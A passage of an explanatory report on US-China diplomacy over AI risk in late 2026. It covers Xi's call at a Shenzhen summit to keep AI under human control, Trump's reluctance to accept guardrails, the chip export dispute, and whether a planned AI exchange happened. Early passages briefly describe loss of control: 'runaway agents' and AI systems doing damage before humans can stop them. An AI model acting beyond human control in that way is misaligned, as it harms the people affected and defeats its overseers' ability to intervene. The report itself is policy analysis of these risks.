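He had already told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should prevent a loss of control over AI. In September, according to China Daily, he asked Trump for joint efforts against the "misuse and abuse" of AI. By November he was raising loss of control with Trump too. Misuse means that people do harm with a system that works as they intend, while a loss of human control means that the system itself does something nobody wanted. Bessent's phrase "runaway agents" also describes a loss of control.

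Beijing had probably not dropped Guo's position, since Mao had repeated most of it three days earlier, including the pairing of development with governance. More likely, China stresses different things to different audiences. Its officials call for fair access and object to exclusive groups when they address the world, while Xi talked to the US president about the risk that their two governments can most directly reduce.

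The different occasions also explain some of the contrast. Guo was answering a reporter's general question and announcing that talks would take place. By November the governments had agreed that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits", and Xi, who had time for perhaps one sentence on AI in a short meeting, chose to talk about the risks. That choice matters because it appears in a leaders' readout. Chan had said in October that official talks need a "green light from the top in China", and Xi's sentence gives Chinese officials a reason to work on safety even if they make no progress on exports.

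Xi did not explain what human control means. It could mean that a person approves every important action, or only that someone can stop the system when it goes wrong. The first meaning would rule out many products that companies in both countries already sell, because people use AI agents to avoid approving every step. The second is easier to accept but gives little protection if an agent can do damage in minutes, before anyone notices.

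Xi and Biden's 2024 commitment in Lima was much narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's words in Shenzhen apply to all AI, at all times, and he did not mention weapons. He could easily have mentioned them, since he and Trump were also meeting Vladimir Putin there. Mao had said the three presidents would discuss strategic stability among major countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

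Another difference from Lima is that Xinhua attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone and does not report that Trump agreed. In Lima, both presidents affirmed the sentence on nuclear weapons. The remarks Xinhua attributes to Trump are about keeping relations stable and not supporting independence for Taiwan. Still, Bessent's phrase about human judgement is so close to Xi's that officials could probably draft a joint statement easily. They would find it harder to agree on how to check whether a developer was complying.

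Xinhua reported one joint decision, to draw up an "action plan" for the constructive relationship of strategic stability. Since Guo had called the AI dialogue integral to that relationship, the plan might give the dialogue a timetable, but Xinhua did not list the plan's contents. It also did not mention the dialogue by name, the incident channel or the exchange due that month. Directly after the passage on AI, Xinhua reported Xi's warning that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions. A crisis over Taiwan would probably disrupt the AI talks too.

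### Trump's position and the chip dispute

Trump was unlikely to want much more than the channel. When he and Xi agreed on it in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. His administration also rejects global rules for AI, as Kratsios had said in February. An alert system fits this policy, because a government can warn another about an accident without limiting what its companies build. Xi's request to "ensure" that AI always remains under human control is harder to reconcile with the policy, because a government might have to stop a company from releasing a model that it could not control.

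*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen were about other subjects: Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and trade. He said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

The meeting took place amid what Ng calls fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Huang had already resigned from Nvidia. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls on semiconductors, and that the two sides might prefer to start with it. Trump also had a domestic reason to choose farming, since his party had just lost ground in agricultural states in the midterm elections.

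Neither side appears to have given way on chips in Shenzhen. The new Board of Trade is little help because it is working only on tariff cuts for non-sensitive goods, which plainly exclude advanced AI chips. In September the governments had left technology restrictions to later trade talks and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. In early December, Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss the chip controls in person was the Group of 20 summit in Miami later that month.

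### Did the November exchange take place?

There seems to be no public record that the planned AI meeting in Shenzhen took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. On 10 November, he said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. No list of participants or readout from either side appears to have come out since.

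Officials may have met during the summit without announcing it. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark of 10 November and would technically keep the September promise. Or the exchange may have been delayed, as the first talks were in the summer.

Beijing's handling of another new body, the Board of Trade, makes a full but unannounced session on AI less likely. On 19 November China's Commerce Ministry said that the board had held its first meeting by video on the 13th and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon, as Ng reports. If AI officials had held a similar meeting, the ministry would have had little reason to keep quiet about it. A short conversation could more easily have gone unannounced, since in September Xinhua gave the New York talks on AI only one sentence, at the end of a readout about trade.

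Xi's words of 19 November appear to be the last major Chinese statement on the subject before early December. A spokesperson may have answered a question about the dialogue since then, and a reply as brief as Mao's in September could easily have drawn little notice.
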